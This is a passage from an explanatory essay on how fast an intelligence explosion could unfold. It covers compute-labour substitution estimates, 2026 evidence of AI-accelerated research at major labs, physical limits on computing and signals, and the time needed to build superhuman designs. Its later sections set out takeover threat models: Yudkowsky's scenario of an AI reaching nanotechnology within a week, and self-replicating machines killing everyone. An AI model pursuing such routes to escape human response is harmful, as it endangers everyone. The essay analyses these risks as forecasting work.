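A software explosion would greatly increase the number of AI researchers while the supply of chips stayed almost fixed. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a million extra researchers might spend most of their time waiting for them. But better researchers might choose their experiments more carefully, or learn from small experiments what others could learn only from large ones.

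Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out which effect is stronger. They combine research compute *K* and labour *L* into a single quantity of research effort, *F*:

*F* = [*γK*^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*) + (1 − *γ*)*L*^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*)]^(*σ*/(*σ* − 1))

The number *γ* is the weight of compute. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily labour can replace compute. Suppose the two have equal weight, compute stays fixed, and labour grows a hundredfold. If *σ* is 2, research effort grows about thirtyfold. If *σ* is ½, research effort almost doubles, and no amount of extra labour could more than double it.

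When *σ* is above 1, an explosion is possible if the extra labour outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas, as in Jones's equation. When *σ* is below 1, extra labour soon stops helping, so an explosion is possible only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible because, if it were true, human researchers could have set off an explosion on their own.

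Even with a shortage of chips, AI research could still undergo the kind of one-time increase in speed that Ord considers dangerous. If *σ* is ½ and compute has a weight of one tenth, unlimited labour could multiply research effort by ten.

To estimate *σ*, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. They looked at how much compute the companies used per employee as wages rose relative to the price of compute. A company that can easily replace labour with compute will buy much more compute when labour becomes relatively expensive. This approach gave a *σ* of 2.58, which means that a doubling of wages relative to compute prices goes with a sixfold rise in compute per employee. If this estimate is right, compute and labour are good substitutes, and a shortage of chips would not prevent an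 explosion.

In their other approach, Whitfill and Wu count experiments instead of raw compute. If researchers have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, each experiment needs more compute as the best models grow. A company whose compute grows tenfold while its largest model also grows tenfold can run no more of these experiments than before. With this approach, they found a *σ* of −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

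Neither result is secure. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio taken from one news report about OpenAI in 2024. In the approach that counts experiments, this means assuming that the number of experiments a company can run never changed, so the data contain almost no information about what more experiments would achieve. They concede that this estimate could be badly wrong. The estimate from raw compute rests on better data, but if it were correct, allowing for the size of the largest models should not have changed the answer, and doing so changed it completely.

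### Measurements from late 2026

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) provides more direct evidence. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They estimate that the company's scores on its capability index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

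METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. It saw no evidence that a shortage of compute for experiments, or any other bottleneck, would stop further progress over the following 12 months. This finding fits better with Whitfill and Wu's result for raw compute than with their result for experiments. But METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it is not confident in its conclusion about them.

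The estimate of 1.9 also depends on the method used, with other reasonable choices giving anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. The estimate could be too high because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, where recent training methods work best, and because Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR also lists reasons it could be too low, including signs that some growth rates have risen further in recent months. Outsiders can't easily judge whether it is too high or too low, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, arguing that this evidence could help other developers go faster.

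*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Part of the improvement may reflect changes in which tasks people chose to give the agents.

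OpenAI's own version of the capability index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is about 17% faster than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year for leading models since late 2024. The difference is much smaller than the one METR found at Anthropic. The comparison is rough, because the periods overlap and Epoch AI's figure does not measure OpenAI's earlier pace.

OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answers were up to 40% of their team or 30% of its computing power. If chips were the only limit on research, nobody should accept such a large cut in computing power to keep the agents. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that labour was still scarce enough in 2026 for AI to contribute a good deal to research.

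Google DeepMind was more cautious in October. Its safety report on the model Gemini 4 Argon found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026) on the Russian technology site iXBT. AI wrote more than three quarters of the company's production code, but about 88% of changes still needed human work. An index of 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before, but this 30% increase in pace was not statistically significant. DeepMind attributed Argon's above-trend score to more investment and computing power.

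A difference that isn't significant may still be real, and an increase of 30% would match the low end of METR's range for Anthropic. At the end of November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, attributed the company's faster progress to advances in recursive self-improvement, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*. He may have had newer evidence, since DeepMind had released more models by then, but the interview included no measurement to compare with the October figures.

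### Busy researchers and faster progress

Individual researchers report much higher numbers. Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR considers this very weak evidence, partly because the staff answered casually and partly because one person's productivity is not the same as a whole company's pace.

Anthropic's staff also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) infers from this figure that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

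A large gain in productivity could produce only a small gain in progress if chips are scarce. With equal weights and a *σ* of ½, Whitfill and Wu's equation turns 12 times as much labour into only 1.8 times as much research effort. This is close to METR's estimate, but the match proves little, since the weights are invented and the staff may have overestimated their productivity. AI tools may also help less than people hope. In METR's trial in early 2025, software developers took 19% longer to complete their tasks when they could use AI. METR (2026) thought the tools had probably become more helpful a year later, but could not measure by how much, because many developers no longer wanted to join a study that required them to work without AI.

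### Acceleration with people still in charge

Sceptics are right that nobody has demonstrated open-ended self-improvement, in which an AI system keeps producing better successors without human help. OpenAI's researchers credited people with most of the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although some pretraining researchers had developed ideas jointly with an agent. Anthropic staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company was "pretty far from the end state" of recursive self-improvement, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*.

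But research can accelerate a lot before it becomes autonomous. If METR is right, Anthropic's pace doubled while people were still choosing the direction of the research. So the lack of full automation is poor evidence that progress will stay at its old speed.

It is harder to tell whether the acceleration will cause further acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A new method like this can raise the pace once without making the next increase easier. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025. A one-time gain and the start of an intelligence explosion could both look like a doubling in the first year.

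In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also notes that Greenblatt had expected research to speed up by only 15% to 30% in 2026, so METR's estimate surprised even a close observer. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to its September 2026 report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*. The company also cautions in the report that overall progress probably won't rise as fast as the amount of code or the number of experiments.

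The measured pace is still far too slow for a thousandfold gain in days. If METR's doubling applies to effective compute, such a gain now takes about a year and a half instead of three years. Doubling effective compute every day would be another 50 times faster. The pace of progress would reach that level in between five and six years if it doubled every year, and in about 17 months if it doubled every three months. No laboratory has reported its pace doubling anywhere near as often as every three months.

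A sudden jump could make such extrapolations useless. Once AI can do the last research tasks that need people, a company could put huge numbers of AI researchers to work at once. Davidson and colleagues think the shift from human-driven to AI-driven progress could take from months to decades, and could raise the pace twofold or a hundredfold. So far AI has taken over one kind of research task after another, which makes a jump within days less likely. But if a few difficult tasks are holding back the rest, most of the acceleration might come only when AI can do the last of them.

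## What limits does physics set on computing and communication?

The pace of AI research in 2026 depends on chips, training runs and people, but no law of nature requires the delays they cause. Physics does limit how little heat a calculation can give off, how quickly matter can change from one state to another, and how fast a signal can travel. Today's computers are far from the limits on heat and switching speed, but their signals already travel at close to the speed of light.

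### Energy and erasure

The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that a computer has to give off heat whenever it erases information. The least possible heat for one bit is

*E* = *kT* ln 2

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy, *T* is the temperature above absolute zero, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature this comes to about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The reason, as Bennett (2011) explains in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, is that erasure turns two possible states of the machine, 0 and 1, into one. The laws of motion never merge two states of the world, so the difference between them has to survive somewhere else, usually in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. An experiment confirmed the principle in 2012, according to Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*.

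Ordinary chips use about a million times Landauer's minimum energy each time they switch, Thornton (2026) estimates in *RENESIS*. They represent a 1 by charging a small piece of circuit, and later release that energy as heat. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate how efficient such chips could become. They allow 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum for storing a bit reliably, and add the energy needed to charge the wires between transistors. Their central estimate is that these chips could become about 200 times as efficient as Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip when they wrote.

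Landauer's bound applies only to erasure, so a computer that never erased anything could escape it. Programmers can rewrite any deterministic calculation as a series of reversible steps, Bennett points out, provided the computer keeps a copy of its input. The energy cost of each step can then approach zero, but only as the machine runs more and more slowly. Circuits that recover their charge show the same trade-off. If a circuit has resistance *R* and capacitance *C*, and charges slowly to a voltage *V* over a time *τ*, Thornton gives the energy it loses as

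*E* = (*RC*/*τ*) × *CV*²

A reversible circuit that takes ten times as long over each operation loses a tenth as much energy per operation. It also does a tenth as many operations per second, so it draws a hundredth of the power. A hundred slow circuits could therefore run on the power of one fast circuit and do ten times as much computing in total, but any single chain of reasoning would take ten times as long. Reversible computing could support many more minds, or larger ones, without making any of them think faster.

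The savings so far are small. Science News reports in *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* that Ice River, a reversible test chip from Vaire, used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. Loss (2026) proposes a more radical design in *Classical Reversible Computation by Quantum Coherence*. It would compute with electron spins and might use less energy per operation than Landauer's minimum. It would work at four degrees above absolute zero, where a refrigerator needs at least 74 joules to pump one joule of heat to room temperature.

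### The fastest possible step

Landauer's bound says nothing about time. A limit on speed comes from quantum mechanics: Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, showed that the average energy of a system limits how many distinguishable states it can pass through each second. If the energy above the system's lowest state is *E*, each change takes at least

Δ*t* = *πħ*/2*E*

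where *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant, about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. One joule is enough for about 6 × 10³³ changes a second.

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd applied this formula to an imaginary one-kilogram laptop. If all its mass were available as energy (*E* = *mc*²), it could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Splitting the work among more processors would not help, because each would get a smaller share of the energy.

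The memory of Lloyd's laptop would be a plasma at about 600 million degrees, which he compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if the laptop made only one mistake in ten billion operations, correcting the mistakes would require about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the output of the Sun.

A computer that stays solid has a lower maximum speed. Sandberg (1999) notes in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* that above about 10¹⁵ changes a second, the energy involved exceeds the strength of chemical bonds and molecules start to break up. Lloyd estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter with one bit on each atomic nucleus could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ arithmetical operations a second, each of which takes thousands of elementary operations, so it falls short of Lloyd's figure by more than 20 orders of magnitude.

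But heat would stop most computers long before that. If each of the 10⁴⁰ operations erased one bit at room temperature, Landauer's bound implies about 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, more than a hundred times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Markov considers limits like Lloyd's too loose to constrain any practical computer. He writes that under those limits Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, could continue for another 150 to 600 years, compared with 10 to 20 years in the chip industry's roadmap at the time.

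### How much room is left

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) looks for limits that would matter in practice and expresses the remaining room for progress in orders of magnitude of effective compute.

| Source of growth | Room left | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 12 | Comparison with human learning |
| Chip technology | About 6, of which 2 with present kinds of chip | Landauer's bound |
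| Chip production on Earth | About 5 | Available solar energy |
| Chip production in space | About 9 more | The Sun's whole output |

Adding orders of magnitude means multiplying the factors behind them. Software and chip technology together allow about 18 orders of magnitude. Production on Earth raises the total to 23, and production in space raises it to 32.

The software figure starts from a guess that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations. Forethought assumed that GPT-6, then hypothetical, would need 10²⁹ operations to train, and that each would be about as useful as an operation in the brain. The model would then learn 100,000 times less efficiently than a person, which leaves room for at least five orders of magnitude of improvement. Brains aren't optimal either, since people spend little of their lives on focused study and evolution is a blind search for better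 designs. Forethought allows another 4 to 10 orders for this, making 9 to 15 in all, and uses the middle of that range. Davidson and colleagues give 12 in the body of their report and 13 in its summary, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty.

That calculation uses no law of physics, and its result depends heavily on the starting point. Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which suggests that developers may already have used up part of the room for improvement. If a system as capable as the imagined GPT-6 needs only 10²⁶ operations, the gap to human learning is two orders of magnitude instead of five, and the middle of the range falls from 12 to 9.

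The figure for chips has a firmer basis. At Landauer's minimum, one joule can erase about 3 × 10²⁰ bits. Forethought assumes that an 8-bit arithmetic operation erases about ten bits, so a perfect irreversible chip could do 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. That is 6.5 orders of magnitude more than the roughly 10¹³ that chips managed in 2025. However, this calculation includes no margin for reliability, and the 10- to 100-fold margin that Ho and colleagues allow would reduce the gain by one or two orders of magnitude. Reversible chips could add some back.

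The estimate of a 200-fold improvement for present kinds of chip is also uncertain. Ho and colleagues give ranges for the energy of a switch, the number of switches per operation, and the length and voltage of the wires, then draw values at random from those ranges thousands of times. The results have a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five, so the improvement could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold.

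For production, Forethought estimates that AI chips use 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity and supposes this share could grow a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures. Multiplying the two gives a factor of 300,000, or about five orders of magnitude. The calculation doesn't account for how much waste heat the Earth could shed.

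Forethought describes this as a rough research note, and Davidson and colleagues add that progress could slow long before any of these limits. Still, physics allows AI far beyond today's unless the estimates are wrong by many orders of magnitude. Twelve orders of magnitude are about 40 doublings, which would take 12 years if effective compute kept growing tenfold a year, or 40 days at one doubling a day, the theoretical maximum that Davidson and colleagues discuss.

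### Heat against distance

Heat has already slowed the growth of processor speeds. Markov recounts that in 2004 Intel abruptly cancelled a 4-gigahertz processor (four billion cycles a second) because it would have needed awkward cooling. Industry forecasts had predicted 10 gigahertz for chips that ended up running at 3 or 4. Manufacturers instead put more processors on each chip, which increases total computing but helps only with work that can be divided among them.

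Some calculations can be split among many processors. A single processor needs about a million steps to add a million numbers, but enough processors adding pairs at the same time can finish in 20 rounds. In other calculations, such as the paths of three bodies under gravity, each step depends on the result of the previous one. Even when work can be split, distance limits the speedup because the processors have to exchange signals. Markov cites a proof that if a calculation takes *N* steps on one processor, any number of processors filling three-dimensional space still need a time that grows at least as the fourth root of *N*. For a trillion steps, the fourth root is a thousand.

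The faster a computer runs, the smaller it must be for its parts to stay synchronized. Light travels only 16 centimetres during one cycle of an H100, and signals in real wires are slower. But a compact machine is hard to cool. Doubling its width gives it eight times the volume to produce heat and only four times the surface to lose it through. Sandberg describes the resulting dilemma for very large computers, which have trouble getting rid of heat if they are compact and suffer from delays if they are spread out.

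A machine could think tens of thousands of times faster than a person, and perhaps millions or billions of times faster, according to *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Transistors can switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second. Even if the work of one neural spike took a thousand transistor operations in a row, a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person. This shows that transistors are fast enough, but it leaves out the time and energy needed to move data between them. Markov says most of the delay in modern chips comes from the wiring.

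A rough calculation shows how much the power needed to run a fast mind depends on the efficiency of the hardware. Forethought's figure of 10²⁴ operations for a lifetime of learning, spread over 30 years, is about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A mind running a million times faster would need 10²¹. This would take about a million H100s and 700 megawatts, the output of a large power station. It would take about 3.5 megawatts at the maximum efficiency Ho and colleagues estimate for present kinds of chip, and about 30 watts at Forethought's Landauer limit.

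A million chips would fill a building several hundred metres across. Light crosses 500 metres in less than two millionths of a second, but that would feel like almost two seconds to a mind running a million times faster than ours. The fastest nerve fibres carry a signal across a human brain in one or two thousandths of a second. Such a mind, if built with today's chips, would therefore need a design whose parts rarely wait for one another. Much more efficient chips could shrink it to the size of a room or smaller, so this is an engineering obstacle.

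### Quick locally, slow globally

Better chips don't shorten the time signals take to travel long distances. In *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018), Sandberg examines "time compression", the shrinking of the time a computer needs to finish a task. He finds that computing is far from its physical limits, with switching speeds about five orders of magnitude below what molecules could withstand. Communication speed is essentially at its limit, since radio waves travel at nearly the speed of light and signals in optical fibre at about 70% of it. Engineers can still send far more data at once, but they can't make the first bit arrive much sooner.

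Light takes 67 milliseconds to travel half-way round the Earth, a distance of about 20,000 kilometres. A mind running a million times faster than a human one would experience that delay as about 18½ hours.

| Distance | Time for light, one way | As felt at 10,000 times human speed | As felt at a million times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kilometre | 3.3 microseconds | 0.03 seconds | 3.3 seconds |
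| London to New York | 19 milliseconds | 3 minutes | 5 hours |
| Half-way round the Earth | 67 milliseconds | 11 minutes | 18½ hours |
| Earth to the Moon | 1.3 seconds | 3½ hours | 15 days |

Sending a question to the far side of the world and getting an answer would take 37 hours of the mind's own time, or more than two days through optical fibre. A straight path through the planet would reduce the one-way trip to 43 milliseconds, or about 12 hours to the fast mind. Neutrinos can travel that path, but they are too hard to detect to be useful for ordinary communication.

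A very fast mind could thus hold a long debate with a copy in the next room, but replies from a copy on another continent would seem as slow as letters. If distant copies waited for instructions from a single centre, they would lose most of their advantage in speed. It would be better to give them general plans and let them act on their own judgement, though they might then disagree or duplicate one another's work.

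These limits don't give people much protection. A question and answer between opposite sides of the Earth take 134 milliseconds, less time than most people need to react to a flash of light. A thousand consecutive exchanges take a little over two minutes. Signal delay would add a day to an intelligence explosion only if the process required about 650,000 of these exchanges in a row, and a project could avoid nearly all of them by keeping its computers in one place.

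### From fast thought to fast action

Some actions consist entirely of sending information. An AI can start writing software, placing orders or persuading people online as soon as it decides what to do, and the delay then depends on the network. The people it contacts still read and reply at human speed.

Sensing also slows down a fast mind. A camera that takes a million times as many pictures per second collects a millionth of the light in each one, so the pictures become dark and grainy. Sandberg says that to fast sensors, "the world is dim and noisy". Beyond a certain rate, taking pictures more often reveals almost nothing new unless the scene is very bright.

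Machines that move things, which engineers call actuators, are slower still. Sandberg's estimate of how long a controller waits for a response is, in seconds,

*t* = (2/*v* + *K*) × *L*

where *L* is the size of the actuator, *v* the speed of the signal and *K* a measure of how sluggish the actuator is. Suppose a robot arm one metre long takes half a second to respond. The signal accounts for about seven billionths of a second, and the arm's own movement for practically all the rest. To a mind running a million times faster than ours, the half second would last almost six days.

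Better arms could be much quicker, but not a million times quicker. A push travels through a solid object at the material's speed of sound, which is about 17 kilometres a second in diamond. The far end of a metre-long diamond arm would not start moving until 59 microseconds after something pushed the near end, which the fast mind would experience as about a minute. Long before reaching that limit, the arm would have to survive enormous forces. Swinging it through a metre in a thousandth of a second would take an acceleration about 400,000 times that of gravity, and every tenfold cut in the time would multiply the acceleration by a hundred.

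Thinking faster can still improve actions, even when it can't speed them up. A car's airbag controller has 15 to 30 milliseconds from the start of a crash to decide whether to inflate the airbag. Sandberg notes that electronics could already do this in the early 1970s, and that faster computers have since mostly made the decision more sophisticated. Similarly, a mind fast enough to experience each arm movement as lasting days could use that time to plan the next one, and so waste fewer movements.

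An AI could also use smaller machines. In Sandberg's formula, response time is proportional to *L*, so an actuator a thousand times smaller responds a thousand times sooner. The smallest would be molecular machines, but it would first have to get them built with existing, slower equipment.

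## How long would it take to turn superhuman designs into working machines?

An AI that has designed a new machine still has to get it built and find out whether it works. If the design is right the first time, the only delay is making the parts. Otherwise the AI has to work out what went wrong and try again. For the most advanced machines, estimates of the time required range from about a week to more than 30 years. Much of the gap comes from disagreement over how many attempts the AI would need.

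Sandberg lists seven things that might limit how fast intelligence amplifies itself, and one of them is experiments. Loosemore and Goertzel considered all seven and concluded that none was likely to stop machine intelligence from rising to a thousand times the human level.

| Candidate limit | Loosemore and Goertzel's reply |
|---|---|
| Economic growth | AI projects would drive growth, as countries raced to finish first |
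| Investment | A working human-level system would attract plenty of money |
| Experiments | Cleverer researchers would find quicker ways to do them |
| Software complexity | The AI could leave its software alone and move to faster hardware |
| Hardware supply | A shortage would slow only the early stages |
| Bandwidth | Researchers can divide most problems into parts that need little communication |
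| Speed of light | Electronic signals could be a thousand times faster than the brain's before this mattered |

Most of these replies are about computers, but the reply about experiments matters most for building machines, because an AI can't find out whether a new alloy will crack just by using faster hardware. Loosemore and Goertzel observe that companies complain about a shortage of good researchers, not that nature is too slow. If experiments already ran as fast as physics allows, it would be an odd coincidence that science had reached its limits on talent and on experimental speed at the same time. More probably, extra scientists would discover faster methods.

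This is a good reason to expect some improvement, but it doesn't show how much. Loosemore and Goertzel say they have no solid basis for guessing where the limits lie. They also expect nanoscale engineering to speed up many slow processes, but that would be little help to an AI still trying to invent it.

### Which experiments could go faster

With enough equipment, an AI could test 10,000 materials in the time it takes to test one, but only if it can choose all 10,000 in advance. If each result determines what to try next, the tests have to happen one after another.

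It could also make experiments smaller. Many chemical processes have to wait for molecules to drift together, and the time this takes rises with the square of the distance:

*t* ≈ *L*²/2*D*

Here *L* is the distance and *D* measures how quickly the molecules spread. For a small molecule in water, *D* is about 10⁻⁹ square metres per second, so the molecule takes about eight minutes to drift one millimetre, but only half a millisecond to drift a thousandth of a millimetre. However, shrinking the container doesn't speed up a reaction that is slow even after the molecules meet, and a small model can't show every problem a large machine will have.

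Simulation could replace some experiments entirely. Quantum mechanics describes how molecules behave, but exact calculations soon become too large for an ordinary computer. Describing *n* particles that can each be in two states may take 2^*n* numbers. For 50 particles that is about 10¹⁵, and for 300 it is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Chemists therefore use approximations, which often work well but need checking. *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence*, an essay from an online forum, points out that physicists who claim to derive a result from first principles often ignore details, a step that only experiments can justify. It calls outright simulation of complex nanomachines "exceedingly unlikely". An AI could avoid part of this difficulty by choosing designs that are easy to simulate.

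Some tests are necessarily slow. Cells take time to grow, and the surest way to learn whether a part lasts a year is to run it for a year. Engineers often speed up durability tests with heat or heavy loads, but they first have to know that these cause the same failures as ordinary use.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some waiting is unavoidable. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, on their book's website, they compare it to the hour a shopper spends choosing groceries, which getting to the shop faster doesn't shorten. But they expect a superintelligence to reduce the waiting too. It might realise that existing data already contain the answer, or combine several tests and separate the results afterwards. It might also build a device that works whichever of its guesses is correct. Early GPS engineers did something similar when they allowed for clocks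 both with and without a correction for relativity.

Yudkowsky and Soares's historical evidence is mixed. The Human Genome Project finished two years ahead of its 15-year schedule, and its researchers used better methods to map most of the genome in the last two years. A project's early pace can therefore be a poor guide to what is possible, though the whole effort still took 13 years. They also argue that careful thinkers could tell that general relativity was correct before the eclipse test of 1919, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. But a few equations describe the motion of planets very accurately, while biologists have no comparably simple theory of what the thousands of kinds of interacting molecules in a living cell will do together.

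### A week to nanotechnology

The best-known short estimate comes from Yudkowsky's (2008) chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*. It concerns how soon an AI could develop molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things by putting atoms or molecules exactly where a design requires them. He imagined an AI that thinks a million times faster than a person and has solved the protein folding problem. Proteins are chains of small molecules that fold into complicated shapes, which largely determine what the proteins do. The AI designs proteins, gets existing laboratories to make them, and uses them as crude tools for building better tools. Yudkowsky thought it might have molecular nanotechnology about a week after it solved protein folding.

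Delivery times largely explain the one-week figure. Some laboratories advertised a 72-hour turnaround, so a week allows two rounds of work. That week would feel like more than 19,000 years to the AI, and Yudkowsky suggested that it might think of something better in that time. He presented the scenario as his own speculation.

In his account, the AI needs "rapid infrastructure", a way to change the physical world on a large scale without waiting for people. His main example is nanotechnology, because very small machines work quickly and atoms are available everywhere as identical parts. Once an AI has such infrastructure, he argues, events happen on its timescale and people may have no time to respond.

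In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky describes a similar route that ends with self-replicating machines spreading around the world and killing everyone at once. He calls this his "lower-bound model" of what a sufficiently powerful intelligence could do. He reasons that if physics allows a plan that a person has already thought of, a superintelligence could do at least as well, and probably better.

If the route would work in a week, this part of the build-up phase could take a week or less, since a superintelligence could use that route or find a faster one. A fatal flaw in the route would remove this reason for expecting a superintelligence to be fast, but it wouldn't rule out speed, since there may be other routes.

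### How many attempts?

The time needed depends on how many attempts must follow one another and how long each one takes.

| Attempts in a row | One hour each | Three days each | One month each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 hours | 6 days | 2 months |
| 20 | 20 hours | 2 months | 20 months |
| 200 | 8 days | 20 months | 17 years |
| 2,000 | 12 weeks | 16 years | 167 years |

With a three-day turnaround, almost everything would have to work on the first or second attempt to fit Yudkowsky's one-week timeline, so the AI's predictions would have to be extremely reliable. Suppose a plan has 20 untried steps, all of which must succeed. If the AI has a 90% chance of being right about each step, and its mistakes are independent, the plan has only a 12% chance of working. That chance rises to 82% if the AI is 99% reliable on each step, and to 98% if it is 99.9% reliable. Backup plans would improve these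 odds, but a mistaken assumption that affected many steps could ruin the backups too.

*Contra EY* (2022), a reply to *AGI Ruin*, objects that Yudkowsky simply assumes this reliability. The fast projects it cites all built on decades of earlier work. Lockheed designed and built the P-80 jet fighter in 143 days, and Ryan Airlines built the *Spirit of St. Louis*, in which Charles Lindbergh crossed the Atlantic, in 60 days. Moderna made its first batch of Covid vaccine 45 days after scientists had sequenced the virus. The essay argues that an AI inventing nanotechnology would be more like the Wright brothers, who took four years to build a working aeroplane. Mass production came 23 years later. Vaccines based on messenger RNA took 36 years to get from the first laboratory synthesis to mass manufacture. From cases like these, the essay concludes that a radically new technology takes 30 years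 or more, however intelligent its inventor.

These histories are weak evidence for a minimum development time, because few people may have been working on the problem for much of the period measured. The essay counts 63 years from the first practical submarine to the first one that sank a warship, but one reader replied that nobody was pushing hard on submarines for most of that time. Inventors also had to wait for money, better materials and progress in other fields, and an AI with large resources could avoid some of those delays. Working out how much of the 36 years for messenger RNA was unavoidable would require knowing how long researchers spent waiting for experiments that each depended on the last, which the essay doesn't estimate.

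The Moderna comparison is more useful as evidence against the claim that design is the only hard part. It shows that development can go quickly once a method exists, but also that the method took a long time to create. An AI might be able to create new methods much faster, but the speed of development with an existing method is no evidence that it could.

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism". He argues on his blog, The Technium, that nobody could discover how cells age by reading and contemplating all the existing literature, and that an AI could not work out how to build a fusion reactor in a day by thinking about past experiments. He must be right if the necessary facts are missing from the record. But he is disputing the idea of an instant transformation, and his argument applies much less to an AI that thinks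 for an hour, orders the most informative experiment and thinks again.

Others disagree about whether practice is necessary at all. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that most things can't be done well without practice, and that AI companies lack the data their systems would need for it. It adds that simulations don't solve the problem, because an AI can't judge success at a task it doesn't yet understand. *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic* replies that trial and error is only one way to learn. It argues that people sometimes succeed in fields where failure is fatal, so they must be able to work some things out beforehand, and that a superintelligence would be better at this.

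In 1968, Apollo 8 took three astronauts around the Moon on the first attempt, 134 days after NASA began to consider the idea. This was possible because engineers had already spent years testing engines, heat shields and spacecraft. NASA could use reasoning to combine familiar parts in a new way without a full rehearsal. It is much less clear that reasoning could have replaced the tests of those parts, and many of the parts in Yudkowsky's scenario are new.

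### What AlphaFold showed

When Yudkowsky first described his scenario, some critics doubted that even a superintelligence could solve protein folding without a planet-sized computer. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods. Yudkowsky was right that a machine of modest size could solve this problem, and his critics had confused the computing power needed for an exact simulation with that needed for a good prediction.

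No nanotechnology followed within a week, or within six years, but that isn't a fair test of Yudkowsky's estimate. He assumed an AI that could design sets of proteins to carry out chosen tasks together, and that could think a million times faster than a person. AlphaFold 2 only predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. *Contra EY* lists its limits in 2022, including that it couldn't show how a protein changes shape or how it fits together with metals and other small molecules. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, can predict many of those combinations. Researchers now also use AI to design proteins unknown in nature, but they still make and test many candidates to find ones that work.

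AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures that scientists had worked out by experiment over several decades. Yudkowsky and Soares can cite it as a case where a better reasoner extracted the answer from existing observations. Kelly could reply that scientists had to make those observations first. Nobody has a comparable archive of molecular machines that build other machines, so an AI would have to rely on indirect evidence or start collecting its own data.

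### Are such machines possible?

The one-week estimate also assumes that molecular nanotechnology is possible. The engineer Eric Drexler makes the main case for this in *Nanosystems* (1992), which analyses machines made by mechanosynthesis. In this process, a tool holds a molecule and presses it against the place where it should bond, whereas in ordinary chemistry molecules collide at random and react.

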